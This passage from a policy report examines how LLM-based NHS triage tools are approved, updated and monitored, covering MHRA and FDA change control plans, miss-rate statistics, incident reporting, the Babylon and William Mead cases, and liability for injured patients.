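The most relevant law already in force in Great Britain predates the Commission's report. Since June 2025, it has required manufacturers to run a surveillance system for each device and report serious incidents to the MHRA. The NHS App tool is due to reach all users by April 2028. The new device classes may well not apply by then, because they first need a consultation, which starts in 2027, then a decision and legislation.

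The MHRA also plans to rely more on approvals by trusted foreign regulators, including the FDA, according to *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026). That could spare developers duplicate work. But if the FDA does accept more uncertainty before approval, British patients would be exposed to it too. A system validated on Americans who use urgent-care clinics may also do worse with people writing to an NHS practice.

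### Why a result expires

Regulators base approval on tests of a locked version in a particular population, but the version and the population can both change. Replacing the underlying model, as Google's team did halfway through the AMIE study, creates a system that nobody has tested as a whole. Changing the prompt can do the same. An instruction to "avoid alarming the patient" might make the chatbot more pleasant but also lead it to describe chest pain as probably muscular.

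A developer may not control changes to its product, because many products use a model from another company, which can alter or withdraw it. Katten (2026) notes that manufacturers may have to monitor this foundation model as well as their own software. The FDA has suggested that the model's maker could voluntarily file confidential information about it with the agency. This would help a reviewer understand the model but would not stop its maker from withdrawing it.

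A validation result can also stop applying when the software stays the same. Suppose a system misses 2% of urgent cases with typical symptoms and 20% of those with unusual ones. In a test population where 10% of urgent cases have unusual symptoms, it misses 3.8% of all urgent cases. At a practice with many frail older patients, where the share is 40%, it misses 9.2%. A new virus or a change in who uses the app could also shift this share.

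### Change plans agreed in advance

If every update needed a new approval, developers would leave known faults in place for months. In the United States, developers can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. The developer submits the plan with the original application, listing the changes it expects to make, the tests each must pass and the likely effects on benefit and risk. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan may need one, and the developer cannot use the plan to change the product's intended use.

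The EU's AI Act similarly does not require a new assessment for changes that the developer specified at the first one. The MHRA's draft guidance is meant to give Britain its own mechanism.

A useful plan for triage would specify a sealed set of test cases, a maximum miss rate for each urgency level, and a comparison of every version with the original clinicians. It also needs to limit retries, because repeated attempts make it more likely that a version will pass by luck. If a version's true miss rate is exactly at the maximum, and its whole 95% confidence interval must lie below that limit, it has about a 2.5% chance of passing. If a developer tests 20 such versions, each on new cases, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. If the developer reuses the same cases, they gradually learn to pass that particular test.

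Change plans work best for changes a developer can foresee, such as adding a language or retraining on new data. A plan to replace the model with a better one would be so broad that its tests would have to be nearly as thorough as those for the first approval.

### What a monitor can detect

After approval, a service can watch several signals, none of which measures the miss rate directly.

| Signal | Usual delay | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
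|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients at each urgency level | Hours | A sudden shift after an update | Whether the new pattern is better or worse |
| Repeat contacts | Days | Patients who got worse or were not reassured | People who gave up or went elsewhere |
| Emergency visits, admissions and deaths | Days to months | Serious misses | Harm that never led to hospital |
| Samples that clinicians audit | Weeks | Bad advice, even if it did no harm | Rare errors, and facts the patient never gave |
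| Incident reports | Days to years | Kinds of failure nobody expected | Most errors, and any reliable rate |

The signals are most useful together. If the share of patients sent to emergency care falls from 10% to 7% on the day of an update, the developer should reverse the update before investigating, because hospital data could take weeks to arrive.

A small rise in the rate of missed urgent cases is hard to detect. Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests a month, of which 1,000 are urgent, and an update raises the miss rate from 5% to 7%, or from about 50 misses a month to 70. If the service learned of every miss, and set its alarm so that chance alone would trigger it in about one month in 40, it would have roughly a 79% chance of detecting the change in the first month. If it learned of only one miss in five, known misses would rise from about 10 to 14, and the chance of detection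 would fall to about 24%. A single practice with 1,000 requests a month would go from one miss every two months to about two every three months, which a practice manager could not distinguish from chance. Monitoring therefore has to combine data from many practices, which the developer or a national body is better placed to do than a GP.

Many missed cases are discovered late, if at all. An app may reassure someone about a change in bowel habit in January, and that person may be diagnosed with cancer in September by a hospital that does not know an app was involved. Other patients recover despite the wrong advice, or die at home of what looks like a natural cause.

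By September the version that gave the advice may no longer exist. Investigators would need the full conversation, the model version and the prompt. The AI Act requires organisations to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but that period would have ended by then. Several years would be a sensible period for triage.

### Incidents and who answers for them

Manufacturers in the EU and Great Britain generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone has died. This period starts when the manufacturer learns of the incident, so the deadlines don't apply to cases that nobody connects with the software.

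Software-supported telephone triage failed in the well-documented case of William Mead, a one-year-old who died of sepsis in December 2014 after GPs, an out-of-hours service and NHS 111 all missed chances to help him. NHS England's investigation found that the script the 111 call handler followed was not sensitive enough to the signs of sepsis, and that a doctor taking the call would probably have recognised the need for urgent care. Investigators could find this fault by reading the script, but an LLM has no such script to inspect.

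David Watkins, an NHS consultant, spent several years publishing examples in which an online symptom checker from the British company Babylon appeared to overlook dangerous conditions, including possible heart attacks. Babylon said that he had run about 2,400 tests and that its own experts had found genuine errors in 20. In December 2020 the UK regulator, the MHRA, wrote to Watkins that it shared his concerns. The chatbot was a Class I device, so no outside body had needed to examine it before launch, and the errors came to light because Watkins kept testing it in his own time.

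The new AI inquiry by HSSIB, which investigates safety in England's health service, concerns voice technology in hospitals (*Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI*, 2026). HSSIB also supports the Commission's call for clear lines of accountability.

Proposals differ on who should be responsible for AI devices. American provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The UK Commission prefers shared responsibility, with contracts that state which risks the manufacturer and the healthcare provider each control, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities".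 It also wants patients to have access to redress when care falls short.

It is reasonable to hold the developer and the practice each responsible for what they control. Only the developer can change the model or compare failures across hundreds of practices, and only the practice can ensure that a patient marked urgent gets an appointment that day. But an injured patient may not know which of them failed, and each can blame the other.

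A new EU directive on product liability makes it easier for injured patients to claim compensation. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. The patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume defect or causation when technical complexity makes it too hard to prove. Manufacturers are also liable for defects that their updates introduce. Britain's equivalent law dates from 1987, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers software. A British patient may therefore have to prove negligence by the practice or the developer, which is difficult when neither can explain why the model gave its advice.

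Even when liability is clear, a patient can recover little compensation from a developer that has collapsed. Babylon collapsed in 2023, less than three years after the MHRA's letter. A patient whose missed cancer is discovered years later needs the developer's insurance to cover claims made after the company has closed. A health service can require such cover in its contract before it lets the software work without a clinician.
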